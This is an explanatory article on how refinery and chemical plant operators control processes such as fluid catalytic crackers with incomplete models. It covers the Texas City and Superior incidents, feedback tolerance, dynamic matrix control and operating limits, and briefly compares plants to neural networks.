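# How Operators Run Process Plants with Only Partial Models of Their Dynamics, and What This Offers for Deploying AI

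## What do plant operators know about their process, and what stays unknown?

A process plant, such as an oil refinery, fertiliser works or polymer plant, uses heat, pressure and chemical reactions to turn raw material into products as the material passes through vessels, pipes and furnaces. Operators and engineers have to keep temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions within bounds, so they need some idea of the process dynamics, meaning how those quantities change over time after a disturbance or an adjustment. They always work from a partial model, which predicts some of this behaviour well enough to act on but omits the rest or gets it wrong.

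### Units, control loops and crews

Plants consist of process units, groups of connected equipment that each perform one stage of the work, such as splitting a liquid into a light and a heavy part. BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had 29 oil refining units and four chemical units when an explosion and fires struck it in March 2005, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

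Some units work in batches, where the crew fills a vessel, lets the reaction run, empties it and begins again, so conditions change throughout. Others run continuously, with material always entering and leaving, and spend most of their time at or near steady state, where temperatures, flows and levels stay roughly constant. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers noted in its magazine that university control courses concentrate on steady running, although many manufacturing processes are batch processes (AIChE, 2020). Continuous units also have to start and stop, and these periods are more dangerous than steady running. In 1996 the oil company Amoco, which later merged with BP, reviewed 15 years of its own records and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites both this finding and an industry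 guideline that puts the figure at five times.

Within a unit, automatic control loops make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a loop as sensors that take measurements, a controller that interprets them, and actuators, such as valves and motors, that act on the process. The controller directly adjusts one variable, called the manipulated variable, to keep a measured variable at its setpoint. In one distillation tower at Texas City, a gauge measured the liquid level near the bottom, and a controller opened or closed a valve on an outgoing pipe to keep that level constant. Such loops must handle disturbances of very different sizes. *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory* (Foss, 1973) mentions both the slow drift of temperature between day and night and the slug of water that enters a crude-oil still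 and vaporises explosively.

A board operator works in a control room, watching screens and alarms and changing setpoints and valve positions, often for several units at once. Field operators, called outside operators at some plants, work among the equipment. alis' *Refinery and upgrader process operator*, a job profile from Alberta, lists routine checks, readings, samples and adjustments among their duties. At Texas City, one board operator and three outside operators ran three units in normal operation. Process engineers choose catalysts, track their decay and write the operating procedures, according to Rigzone's *What are the tasks of a chemical process engineer in oil refining*.

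### The fluid catalytic cracker

A fluid catalytic cracker (FCC) is the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. About 500 operate worldwide, and FCCs supplied 35 to 40 percent of US gasoline in 2017, according to the CSB's report on an FCC explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin (CSB, 2022).

This kind of cracking needs a catalyst, but the oil almost immediately fouls the catalyst's surface with coke, a carbon-rich solid. Penn State's *Lesson 7*, part of a course on refining, describes how designers dealt with this. A batch process of 1915 never reached large commercial scale. The Houdry process of 1936 used several fixed beds of catalyst. Coke disabled a bed within about ten minutes, so operators switched the oil to the next bed while they stripped the first with steam and burned off its coke with hot air. The FCC, introduced in 1942, uses a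 powdered catalyst that flows like a liquid when gas passes through it. The powder circulates continually between two vessels, the reactor and the regenerator.

In the Superior unit, oil entered the bottom of a tall vertical pipe called the riser, met hot catalyst and vaporised, then cracked on the way up in about two seconds. At the top, cyclones spun the catalyst powder out of the product vapour, and steam stripped more of the oil from the catalyst. The spent catalyst then dropped into the regenerator through a slide valve, a metal disc that moves across an opening. Air in the regenerator burned off the coke at about 1,300 to 1,350 °F, and a second slide valve let the hot catalyst back into the riser. The vessels containing air and flammable vapour are therefore connected, and during normal running only a tightly controlled balance of pressures keeps the two gases apart.

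Cracking absorbs heat and burning coke releases it, and the catalyst carries the heat from one vessel to the other. For each pound of catalyst that goes round at steady state:

*coke burned × heat of combustion × share of that heat reaching the reactor = heat capacity of the catalyst × (regenerator temperature − reactor temperature)*

Operators choose the reactor temperature to get the products they want. The amount of coke then determines the regenerator temperature. Letzsch (2024) estimates in *Troubleshooting low or high regenerator temperatures* that each extra 0.1 percent of coke by weight raises it by about 40 °F in units that burn the carbon fully to carbon dioxide. With a feed that leaves more coke, hotter catalyst therefore returns to the riser. Less catalyst then has to circulate to hold the reactor at temperature, which changes how much coke forms, so trouble in either vessel affects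 the other. With too little coke, the whole unit can cool and gradually stop running within hours, which is a stability problem studied in control theory.

### Where the knowledge runs out

Such plants are hard to understand partly because so many of their parts affect one another. Foss describes a methanol plant in which an operator adjusts how fast inert gas leaves the process. That gas is also a large part of the fuel for a furnace, so the adjustment changes the steam raised from the furnace's waste heat, then the compressors that the steam drives, and eventually the temperatures in the main reactor. Nobody fully understands every part, and someone who did would still struggle to trace these effects.

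*Partial Control of Complex Chemical Plants I* (Arbel, Huang and colleagues, 1993) expresses this partial knowledge in symbols. The state of the process, *X*, follows a true law, *M\**, which depends on the operators' adjustments, *U*, the disturbances they can measure, *W*, and those they cannot, *N*. Operators see only part of *X*, given by *Y = CX*, where *C* selects the quantities that have instruments. Nobody knows *M\** in full either, so engineers build a simpler model that links the measured quantities.

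Most of *X* goes unmeasured. Some quantities are practically impossible to measure, as Foss notes, others cost too much to measure, and chemical analyses often come back late. One of his examples is the amount of coke on the catalyst in a methanol plant's furnaces, which is probably unknown, differs from furnace to furnace and drifts. Arbel and colleagues write that in large FCC regenerators the temperature across the bed is quite uniform but the coke concentration is not, so operators can't detect the uneven coke by measuring temperature.

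Engineers fill some of these gaps by inference. At lower regenerator temperatures, some oxygen leaves the bed unused and burns in the gas above it, and operators can estimate roughly how much from the temperature difference across the cyclones. Software that makes this kind of estimate is called a soft sensor, which *KANS* (2025) defines as a way to infer hard-to-measure variables from easily measured ones. With few experiments and many input signals, a soft sensor may fit noise, a risk that *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) tries to reduce.

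Reaction rates are another weak point. Several thousand compounds take part in an FCC's chemistry, and the model that Arbel and colleagues use sorts them into ten groups, each treated as one substance. That is detailed enough for their work on control, but they would have to modify the model to predict octane number or gas composition. To estimate how much coke forms, they use a rule that researchers found in the 1940s. It relies on contact time, temperature, feed and the condition of the catalyst, and doesn't require tracking how far the cracking has gone. They stress that this is not at all obvious, and that it may hold only for present catalysts and feeds.

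The caveat matters because feeds and catalysts change. An FCC takes a wide variety of oils. Its operators replace some of the catalyst daily because steam and heat permanently damage it, and they mix in additives to change the mix of products. A new catalyst's effect on *M\** may be unknown, and a model that fitted the old catalyst may not capture it.

Equipment also wears, often where operators can't see it. On 26 April 2018, the crew at Superior was shutting down the FCC for maintenance. At 5:48 a.m. the board operator sent the signal to close the slide valve under the reactor, but his screen showed it still two percent open. One field operator closed it by hand and another tightened it with the hand wheel, yet the catalyst level above it kept falling. Five years of operation had eroded the valve so badly that it left an open path even when properly closed. Air from the regenerator passed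 through the reactor into equipment full of hydrocarbons, which exploded shortly before 10 a.m. A slide valve at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had worn in a similar way over six years. When the unit there went into standby in 2015, all the catalyst in the reactor fell through the closed valve within seven minutes, according to a CSB video that Penn State reproduces.

Then there are instruments that mislead outside the range for which someone calibrated them. The Texas City tower was 170 feet tall, and its level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. During the startup on 23 March 2005 the crew filled the tower far beyond that span. The CSB reconstructed what the transmitter showed and where the liquid really was:

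| Time | Transmitter reading | Level that reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At the Texas City refinery, the level transmitter's reading fell while the tower filled, and the vapour cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m. CSB investigators found that the transmitter's calibration came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975 (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) adds that the calibration did not match the density of the liquid. The transmitter sensed the buoyancy of a submerged body. Once liquid covers the body completely, adding more makes no difference, and the reading follows the liquid's density, which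 drops as the liquid warms. The crew was heating the tower at the time. Operations staff had reported the transmitter as inaccurate before the startup, but supervisors put off the repair.

An operator can know that a gauge has a blind range and still not know the state of the process. The gauge on the Superior reactor could detect catalyst only if the catalyst stood more than 45 feet above the slide valve, so it could read zero while the reactor still held catalyst. The board operator had some sense of this, and told the CSB that "when it gets so low, a lot of indications stop working". He turned to the temperatures, which looked good but did not rule out an open path for air.

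### Mechanism, state and possible failures

These cases differ in some ways that affect what to do about them, but people tend to describe them all as a poor understanding of the process.

Operators sometimes lack an explanation of why the process responds as it does. For example, half a century after the first fluid catalytic cracker (FCC) started up, Arbel and colleagues considered the fine detail of how coke forms and burns much more complex than the published descriptions. Refineries ran the units anyway, because an operator who can see the result of an adjustment can correct it without knowing exactly why it happened.

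The crew at Texas City knew that a tower fills if liquid goes in and none comes out, but they didn't know how full theirs was. They fed it for over three hours with the outlet valve closed. The level gauge was wrong, and the control display did not make the mismatch between inflow and outflow clear. A second level gauge higher up the tower might well have helped them, while a better understanding of the chemistry would not have.

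A crew can also be unaware that a particular failure is possible. Staff at Superior knew about Torrance, where hydrocarbons had flowed backwards into the air side of the unit and exploded in a dust collector that produces sparks, so they switched off their own dust collector early in the shutdown. According to the CSB, they did not recognise that the reverse could happen, with air flowing into the hydrocarbon equipment beyond the reactor. However, Insurance Journal's *'Ineffective' Safeguard Cited in Husky Oil Refinery Blast in Wisconsin* (2018) reports interim CSB findings that the refinery's hazard analysis did list flow in both directions through a failed slide valve, with safeguards that turned out to be ineffective. Husky had considered only a valve that failed while open, but during the shutdown the valve failed while closed.

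The industry already knew about the danger. The company that licensed the technology had given the refinery guidance, in place since 1960, to hold the reactor at a higher pressure than the regenerator during a shutdown, which keeps air out. The refinery's own procedure was the opposite. Crews could therefore learn some of what they don't know from existing documents, without new research.

These gaps can combine. An FCC has an operating region where adjusting air and catalyst flow no longer controls the temperatures. Arbel and colleagues point out that an operator with a limited model does not know where that region is, and that changes in catalyst activity move it considerably. Engineers therefore know that control can be lost this way, but not how close the plant is to losing it on a given day. Foss thought that no amount of study would remove every such uncertainty, and that the designer's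 job was to work out which ones matter and devise controls that work despite them.

A neural network, the type of program behind current AI models, is partly understood in a different way from a plant, because its developers can inspect all of it but predict only some of what it will do. The network turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process has adjusted. Its developers can read every weight and record every intermediate result, so in that narrow sense they have the whole of *X*, which no refinery has. They also know the arithmetic exactly. They mostly lack an account of how those numbers lead to behaviour, and therefore a reliable list of the ways the behaviour could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that how and why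 such models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

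## How can a process be kept stable with an incomplete model?

A controller that measures the result of each adjustment does not need a model of the underlying mechanism, but it needs a rough estimate of the size and direction of an adjustment's effect. A short calculation shows how rough that estimate can be.

### What feedback needs to know

Take one measured output, *y*, and one manipulated variable, *u*, related by

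*y = K·u + d*

*K* is the gain, meaning how far *y* moves when *u* moves by one unit, and *d* is the combined effect of everything else, such as the weather or the feed. The controller has neither number. It has an estimate of the gain, *Km*, and at each step it changes *u* by (target − *y*)/*Km*, which would remove the whole error at once if the estimate were exact. In fact *y* moves by *K/Km* times the error, which leaves

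*new error = old error × (1 − K/Km)*

The disturbance *d* cancels out as long as it stays constant. If it shifts, it produces a new error, which the controller then reduces in the same way. With *Km* = 1 and an initial error of 10, the outcome depends on the true gain:

| True gain *K* | Error at successive steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | converges slowly |
| 1 | 10, 0 | converges at once |
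| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots, then converges |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | never settles |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | diverges |
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | diverges |

The error shrinks whenever *K/Km* is between 0 and 2. The estimated gain must therefore be more than half the true gain. It can be far too high, but the error then shrinks slowly. If the estimate has the wrong sign, 1 − *K/Km* is greater than 1 and the error grows at every step, however small the adjustments are.

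Delay reduces this tolerance. Suppose that each reading is one step old, so that the controller responds to the previous error:

*new error = current error − (K/Km) × previous error*

With *K* = 1.5, which settled before, the errors now run 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. For the errors to settle, the ratio *K/Km* has to stay below 1 with one step of delay, below about 0.62 with two and below about 0.45 with three. Raising *Km* to 3 makes the same process settle (10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25), so engineers can restore stability by correcting more gently. They can also use a model to track corrections that have yet to take effect. A set of university slides, *Overall Objectives of Model Predictive Control*, lists long delays among the reasons for using predictive control.

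In a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC), the sign of an input's effect can depend on which other controllers are running. If the catalyst flow is fixed, blowing more air into the regenerator makes it hotter. If a second controller is adjusting the catalyst flow to hold the reactor temperature, more air goes with a cooler regenerator, at least while the carbon on the catalyst (coke) burns only partly to carbon dioxide. Arbel and colleagues explain that when the regenerator is cooler, more catalyst has to circulate to keep the reactor hot. The extra circulation makes more coke, and burning more coke takes more air.

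They also recount a case that Edwards and Kim published in 1988, in which a crew temporarily switched an FCC's air controller to manual. The reactor temperature controller had the right sign only while the air controller was working. With the air controller in manual, the sign was wrong and the unit drifted to a different steady state, although nobody had touched the reactor controller.

### Partial control

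A plant has many more quantities to keep within bounds than valves to adjust. The usual solution is partial control, which means holding a few well-chosen variables at setpoints so that many others stay within acceptable ranges. Kothare, Shinnar and colleagues remark in *On defining the partial control problem* (1998) that industry used the approach widely although nobody had rigorously defined it.

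In the notation of Arbel and colleagues, engineers work from a simplified model, *M*, of the true law, *M\**. Some of the measured quantities matter for their own sake, either because they describe the product, such as the octane number of gasoline, or because equipment limits them. Call this set *Yp*. The aim is to keep each member between a lower and an upper limit:

*Yp,min ≤ Yp ≤ Yp,max*

With fewer manipulated variables than members of *Yp*, no controller can hold every member at an exact value. Most plants use two layers of control because they lack a nonlinear model detailed enough to calculate every valve position directly. The fast layer holds a small set of measured variables at setpoints, with one manipulated variable for each. The slow layer moves those setpoints when other measurements, including delayed ones such as laboratory analyses, show that a member of *Yp* is drifting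 towards a limit. Arbel and colleagues compare this to trying to steer a whole economy through interest rates, the money supply and taxes.

The fast layer should hold dominant variables, which strongly affect most of what happens in the process. Temperature is often one because it affects the rate of every reaction. Coke burning on the catalyst has an apparent activation energy, a measure of sensitivity to temperature, of 37.5 kilocalories per mole, which implies that it burns about 80 percent faster at 1,250 °F than at 1,200 °F. The state of the catalyst is dominant for a similar reason. A variable can be important without being dominant. When refineries ran their regenerators below about 1,230 °F, they had to control the flue gas temperature tightly to protect the cyclones, but that temperature had no effect on the cracking. Temperature is a poor choice in processes whose reactions respond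 weakly to it, or where the acceptable temperature range is too narrow to allow any adjustment.

Choosing dominant variables works only if there are also enough manipulated variables, a condition Arbel and colleagues call sufficiency. The number needed depends on the true process, the disturbances, the permitted range of *Yp* and the chosen operating region. At a minimum, there must be enough to keep the process stable, a requirement that has a rigorous definition. Keeping the product acceptable is less rigorously defined, because engineers tend to set the acceptable range by what they think the unit can do. Two of the four researchers had often seen a wrongly set range make a plant unstable.

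Every valve and blower has a limited range, so adjustments that correct small disturbances can fail with large ones. Arbel and colleagues therefore count limits on the feed as part of the control scheme. A plant specifies what the feed may contain and mixes it in large tanks to smooth out sudden changes, so that no disturbance is too large or too fast for the controllers. Some refineries protect their FCC this way. Others use the FCC to absorb changes in feed that would disturb the units around it, and accept that they then cannot run it at its best.

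### Two temperatures in the cracker

The two most important temperatures in an FCC are those at the top of the riser, where the cracking ends, and in the dense bed of the regenerator. At a fixed feed rate and feed temperature, these two almost determine the temperature all the way up the riser. For fast adjustments, operators use the air rate, the catalyst circulation rate and, less often, the feed temperature. Slow adjustments include changes to the feed's quality and rate, and the daily replacement of catalyst, which takes days to have much effect. Because an FCC can wind down in hours, the fast adjustments have to keep it stable while the slow ones shift conditions over the longer term.

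The unit needs active care partly because the same settings can lead to more than one steady state. In one, the unit is cold and no cracking occurs. In a useful one, enough coke burns to keep the catalyst hot, and the hot catalyst keeps making coke. Between them there is normally a state that the unit cannot hold without control, and from which it either heats up or cools down. Arbel and colleagues calculate that an FCC needs at least three steady states to be useful, because if it has only one, that one is cold. Adjusting the air or the catalyst circulation can keep the unit near a hot state it has already reached, but cannot take it from cold to hot.

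To compare control schemes, Arbel and colleagues used a detailed simulation in place of a real unit. Each scheme adjusts air and catalyst circulation to hold a different pair of temperatures constant. They then made the catalyst 30 percent more active, or raised the rate of coke formation by 30 percent, and worked out where the unit would settle. For a base case with the riser top at 1,000 °F and the regenerator at 1,184 °F, the changes in conversion (the share of the feed that cracks) and in circulation were:

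| Pair held constant | Conversion, more active catalyst | Circulation, more active catalyst | Conversion, more coke | Circulation, more coke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser and regenerator | +0.8% | +1.1% | −8.8% | −3.4% |
| Riser and rise across the cyclones | +1.1% | +24.7% | −8.3% | +28.1% |
| Riser and stack gas | +1.1% | +55.1% | −8.4% | +68.5% |
| Regenerator and rise across the cyclones | −8.6% | −22.6% | −22.8% | −32.1% |

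The pair of dominant temperatures does best because it keeps conversion about as steady as any other pair and hardly changes the circulation. The base case circulates 8.9 pounds of catalyst per pound of oil, and most units cannot exceed ten, so holding the stack gas temperature would require more circulation than they can deliver. The second pair would also exceed that limit, at about 11, although Arbel and colleagues rate it as acceptable. Even the best pair loses almost 9 percent of conversion when more coke forms, and only slower adjustments can recover it.

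These results all come from a simulation. Its trends reportedly match those in commercial units, but its predictions of the temperature rise across the cyclones are considered less reliable because it assumes that air and catalyst mix evenly. This is another reason to prefer the two dominant temperatures. Engineers can predict their effects from laboratory experiments, whereas the cyclone and stack gas temperatures depend on the design of the particular unit.

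The favoured pair also has limits. As the air rate rises, the regenerator temperature reaches a maximum. A little more air then makes no difference to the temperature, so the gain *K* is zero and a controller can't use air to hold the temperature there. At that point, operators control the leftover oxygen instead. At the lowest workable air rate, the gain becomes infinite, so no estimate *Km* is high enough and operators must adjust something else, such as feed temperature. Changes in the catalyst or additives can move these boundaries. In the simulation, halving the catalyst's activity at the same riser temperature left no hot state that was stable without control, and a small amount of an additive that helps carbon monoxide burn made the hot states stable again.

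Crews need at least a rough idea of which setpoints will work. Arbel and colleagues write that crews often lack even that, so the operator has to search for a stable range. The search is less dangerous because the unit responds slowly. Designers deliberately give these reactors enough thermal inertia that temperatures take at least an hour or two to change, so an operator who sees the regenerator cooling has time to act. Academic control theory drew many of its ideas from aerospace, where a fast response is essential, but in an FCC one wind-down costs more than the profit that better control could bring in three months. Some loops, such as those for pressure, still have to be fast.

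### Step tests and dynamic matrix control

In 1969 Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed a way to control several interacting variables by measuring how they respond, with no equations for the chemistry. Skogestad and Adams (2025) reprint the proposal in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* and credit the method to him alone. Cutler first tried it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He managed the catalytic cracking department, so he didn't need permission. He and a colleague, Brian Ramaker, presented the method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), at a conference in 1979. According to the control theorist Manfred Morari, it worked even though it was essentially impossible to understand.

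Prett, Ramaker and Cutler's (1982) patent, *Dynamic Matrix Control Method*, uses an FCC as its example. The unit has four manipulated variables: the feed rate, the feed temperature, the air rate and a temperature setting that governs catalyst circulation. Its two controlled variables are a pressure and a measure of how close the regenerator is to afterburning, in which gas burns above the catalyst bed. Engineers build the model with step tests. They change one manipulated variable by a fixed amount, large enough to stand out from the noise, and hold the others constant. They record both controlled variables every two minutes for 70 minutes, by which time the readings have levelled off, then repeat the test with the next manipulated variable. Each test gives 35 readings of each controlled variable, so the four tests give a model of 280 numbers.

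To predict the effect of several moves, the method scales the measured responses and adds them up. Suppose that one extra unit of air raises a temperature by 1, 3 and 4 degrees after two, four and six minutes. If the controller adds two units now and takes one away two minutes later, the prediction is:

- after two minutes, 2 × 1 = 2 degrees
- after four minutes, 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 degrees
- after six minutes, 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 degrees

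Every two minutes the computer predicts how far each controlled variable will stray from its setpoint if nobody does anything more. It then calculates 15 future moves for each manipulated variable that would make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If *E* is the list of predicted errors, *X* the list of moves and *S* the table of step responses, the answer is

*X = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀE*

where *Sᵀ* is *S* with its rows and columns exchanged. The computer makes only the first move for each variable and discards the rest. Two minutes later it takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

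The new measurements also correct the model. If a variable is two degrees higher than predicted, the computer shifts the whole predicted curve up by two degrees. It thus treats every discrepancy as a change in the disturbance *d*, even when the real cause is a wrong gain. This often works because later corrections remove the error caused by a moderately wrong gain. The same happens with the one-variable controller with the estimate *Km*, which uses this method but predicts only one step ahead. Engineers can also penalise large moves, which makes the controller cautious in much the same way as a high *Km*.

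DMC became the first of a family of methods called model predictive control. Qin and Badgwell (2003) trace four generations of the family's commercial versions. Skogestad and Adams call model predictive control the most widely used way to control many variables together, and report that most of the larger refineries still use the original form extensively. In 2010 Cutler described a controller that his company had just built for an ammonia plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller, a large-scale example of partial control, adjusted 41 variables to control 160.

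The method assumes that a step twice as large has twice the effect and that separate effects add up. Real processes behave like this only for small enough changes. Cutler acknowledged this in his proposal, writing that engineers could treat a nonlinear system as linear "in the region of interest". Arbel and colleagues show how much the response can change outside that region. At one operating point of their simulated FCC, the gain from air rate to regenerator temperature was 0.73. With 20 percent less coke formation it rose to 1.1, and with 45 percent less it was −1.1. At that last point the unit had also become unstable without control, so a step test would never have levelled off.

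A linear model also has only one steady state for any settings, so it can't show that a change in feed is about to make an FCC lose its hot state, or which setpoints are safe to try. Arbel and colleagues want a rough nonlinear model alongside DMC to show where each linear model is valid and when to retune the controller or change its variables. A textbook chapter, *Model Predictive Control*, warns that inaccurate predictions can make matters worse.

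A step test, which is a planned experiment on a running plant, is harder to do when the process is unstable without control. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) deals with this problem in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The controllers stayed on throughout, and the test added small, irregular changes to the setpoint for the purge gas. Changing a temperature instead could have set off a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat.

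### Designing for an uncertain model

Designers must decide which valves, heaters and coolers a plant will have before there is a plant to test. Reuel Shinnar, one of Arbel's co-authors, studied this problem with his group at City College of New York. Companies mostly use pilot plants to confirm that a process works at a larger scale and seldom to learn its dynamics, and a pilot plant big enough to remove the uncertainty is slow and expensive to build. The group's paper *Partial control. 5. A systematic approach to the concurrent design and scale-up* (2000) argues that designers can compensate for this uncertainty by giving the plant suitable manipulated variables. Operators can then use these to correct the reactor if it runs hotter or makes more coke than the laboratory data suggested.

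Later FCC designs gave operators more control. On some older units, operators could vary the catalyst circulation only slowly and within narrow limits. Most modern units have a slide valve that can vary it by a factor of about three and control the reactor temperature in seconds. Most also have a feed preheater. Very few need the extra heat, but the preheater gives operators another way to adjust the heat balance. Some units also have coolers that remove heat from the catalyst when the feed makes too much coke.

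Arbel and colleagues attach a caveat. When variables interact strongly and the model is highly imperfect, adding more of them to the fast layer may make control harder. A small example with two outputs shows why:

*y₁ = u₁ + u₂*
*y₂ = u₁ + c·u₂*

Suppose the model's estimate of *c* is 1.1. The two adjustments then have almost the same effect, so to raise *y₁* by one unit without changing *y₂*, the controller must raise *u₁* by 11 and lower *u₂* by 10. Correcting the errors step by step as before shrinks them only if the true value of *c* is between 1.0 and 1.2. With a single variable, the errors would shrink even if the true gain were almost double the estimate, but here misestimating one coefficient by about 10 percent is enough to make them grow.

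For this reason, they write, most people hesitate to put more than two manipulated variables in the fast layer unless the others act on a clearly different time scale. Cutler's 41-variable controller suggests that plants can use far more than two when they have a good enough model of the interactions. A new design has no such model, so it is safer to install the extra manipulated variables but adjust most of them slowly. Arbel and colleagues likewise conclude that two fast manipulated variables are usually enough for the FCC and that the rest belong in the slow layer.

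The choice of measurements matters too. Lee (1991), in *Robust Inferential Control*, developed tests for use before detailed design begins. They discard a set of measurements if no linear controller using it could perform well enough across the whole expected range of model error.

### Finding dominant variables

Engineers have mostly picked dominant variables by experience, though researchers later looked for more systematic methods. In *Dominant Variables for Partial Control. 1. A Thermodynamic Method for Their Identification*, Tyreus (1999) observes that a plant's profit usually depends on flows and production rates, which also determine how fast the plant exchanges energy. So he writes one expression for the rate of energy exchange in each process unit. The variables in that expression are the dominant ones, and engineers can ignore the rest of the unit's state. He applied the method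 to simple units and to a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC).

In *PCA-Based Method of Identification of Dominant Variables for Partial Control*, Nandong, Samyudia and Tadé use data to choose which variables to control. They define the dominant set as the smallest group of variables that, when held constant, keeps a chosen performance measure within an acceptable limit despite disturbances. They simulated a two-stage fermentation process that makes ethanol and changed four inputs in every combination, which gave 16 runs besides the normal one. A statistical method that groups variables by how they vary together then narrowed the candidates to nine, and then to four. They controlled two of these, the sugar concentration and the rate of cell growth in the second vessel. When the sugar in the feed changed by 25 percent, yield, conversion and productivity all settled within 0.05 percent of their earlier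 values.

The result is impressive for two simple loops, but it comes from a simulation, and operators of a real plant would probably have to infer the growth rate. Nandong and colleagues say that the method needs no extensive process knowledge, but it does need either a working model or a plant that can safely run at 16 unusual operating points. It also covers only where the process settles, so it can't guarantee good behaviour on the way there.

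They also quote a formal definition of partial control from later work by Kothare's group. It requires that operators be able to bring the performance variables into an acceptable range from any starting point. Taken literally, this definition excludes an FCC whose only adjustments are air and catalyst circulation, because those can't bring it back from the cold state.

### How wrong a model can be

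Other recent work asks how large the difference between plant and model, called plant-model mismatch, can become before predictive control fails. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, let the model's error grow in proportion to the distance from the target and the size of the adjustment:

*model error ≤ c × (distance from target + size of adjustment)*

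If *c* is small enough and the model meets certain other conditions, a controller designed on the model provably brings the real plant to its target. This guarantee holds however far ahead the controller looks, whereas earlier guarantees became weaker as it looked further. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) also derives the largest mismatch that still guarantees stability, jointly with how far ahead the controller looks.

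These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that breaks them may still be stable. Meeting them requires knowing how wrong the model could be and over what range of conditions. Moldenhauer and colleagues also require the model to be exact at the target. If it isn't, one can generally expect the plant to settle near the target at best. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) instead combines predictive control with an adaptive feedback method called funnel control, so that the combination can tolerate a model of the wrong form.

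Mismatch causes a different problem in the slow layer, where a computer often searches for the most profitable setpoints. The common approach refits a model to the latest steady measurements and then optimises it. A method called modifier adaptation also measures how the plant's results change with the settings and corrects the model's slopes to match. It can reach the plant's true optimum with a wrong model, provided the model curves the right way there. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) shows that even a model with no mismatch may not meet this condition, and adds that the slopes are hard to estimate accurately on a real plant.

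Operators also need to notice when a model has stopped working. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, point out that models fitted to data, including learned ones, are generally accurate only near the conditions that produced the data. Their scheme records costs, temperatures and other signs of performance from a period when control was good, and computes how much current performance differs from that record. If the difference passes a threshold, the scheme first adjusts the existing controller. It builds a new model from fresh tests only if this fails, because such tests can disturb the process badly or even require disconnecting it for a while. They tried the scheme on a simulated district heating network.

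Refitting a model helps only if its form is right and some of its numbers have changed. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) lists signs that the form may be wrong: errors stay large after refitting, the new fit does well on the data used to make it but badly on fresh data, the fitted numbers keep hitting their permitted limits, or the model works in one operating regime and fails in another. The paper advises against refitting indefinitely in such cases. Its method can't devise a new form of model while the system runs, so engineers have to devise one.

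## How are operating limits set when causes of failure are only partly understood?

A controller can hold a temperature at its setpoint while that temperature slowly weakens the surrounding steel. Engineers therefore also set limits on important variables. Together these limits form the operating envelope, the conditions within which operators may run the plant. Engineers often have to set them without fully knowing how the equipment fails. At a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in 2010, the limit that the whole industry relied on turned out to be too high. At Martinez, California, in 2023, a heater had no effective limit that required the crew to stop adjusting it and shut it down.

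### The ladder of limits

One variable, such as the temperature of a furnace tube, can have several limits, each with its own response:

| Step | What it marks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | Where operators want the process to run | Normal control |
| Standard limit | Long running beyond it causes damage | Troubleshoot and bring the variable back |
| Critical limit | Fast damage or a release could follow | Stop troubleshooting and take a predetermined action at once |
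| Automatic trip | People have not acted, or not in time | Instruments shut the process down |
| Equipment design limit | The most that designers meant the equipment to withstand | None: the earlier steps should keep the process below it |

North West Redwater Partnership, which runs the Sturgeon refinery in Alberta, defines a safe operating limit as the point where normal troubleshooting ends and a predetermined action returns the process to a known safe state. Engineers who look after pipes and vessels use a related term, the integrity operating window (IOW), for limits on process variables chosen to prevent equipment damage. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association and a major author of its technical standards, covers IOWs in API RP 584, first published in 2014, with a second edition in December 2021.

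API ranks IOWs as critical, standard or informational, and the metallurgical engineer Jerold Danis gives examples of each in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2020). Beyond a critical limit, damage comes quickly, so operators must respond immediately with actions decided in advance. If water at the top of a crude-oil distillation tower is too acidic, for example, they might check the pump that injects a neutralising chemical, inject more of the chemical, or add wash water. Beyond a standard limit, damage builds up more slowly, which usually leaves time to plan a response. Extra sulphur in the feed, for example, speeds up corrosion in parts of the unit hotter than 500 °F. Informational limits apply to variables that operators can't readily control, such as nitrogen in the feed, which can eventually lead to salts that pit the metal. Engineers follow trends in these variables to anticipate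 problems.

Companies disagree on whether a critical IOW and a safe operating limit are the same thing. Inter Pipeline, a Canadian pipeline company, treats them as equal in its slides *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows*, but lists agreement on terminology among its current challenges. At North West Redwater, process engineers keep the safe operating limits and equipment engineers manage the IOWs. The two groups review their lists together to find gaps and overlaps.

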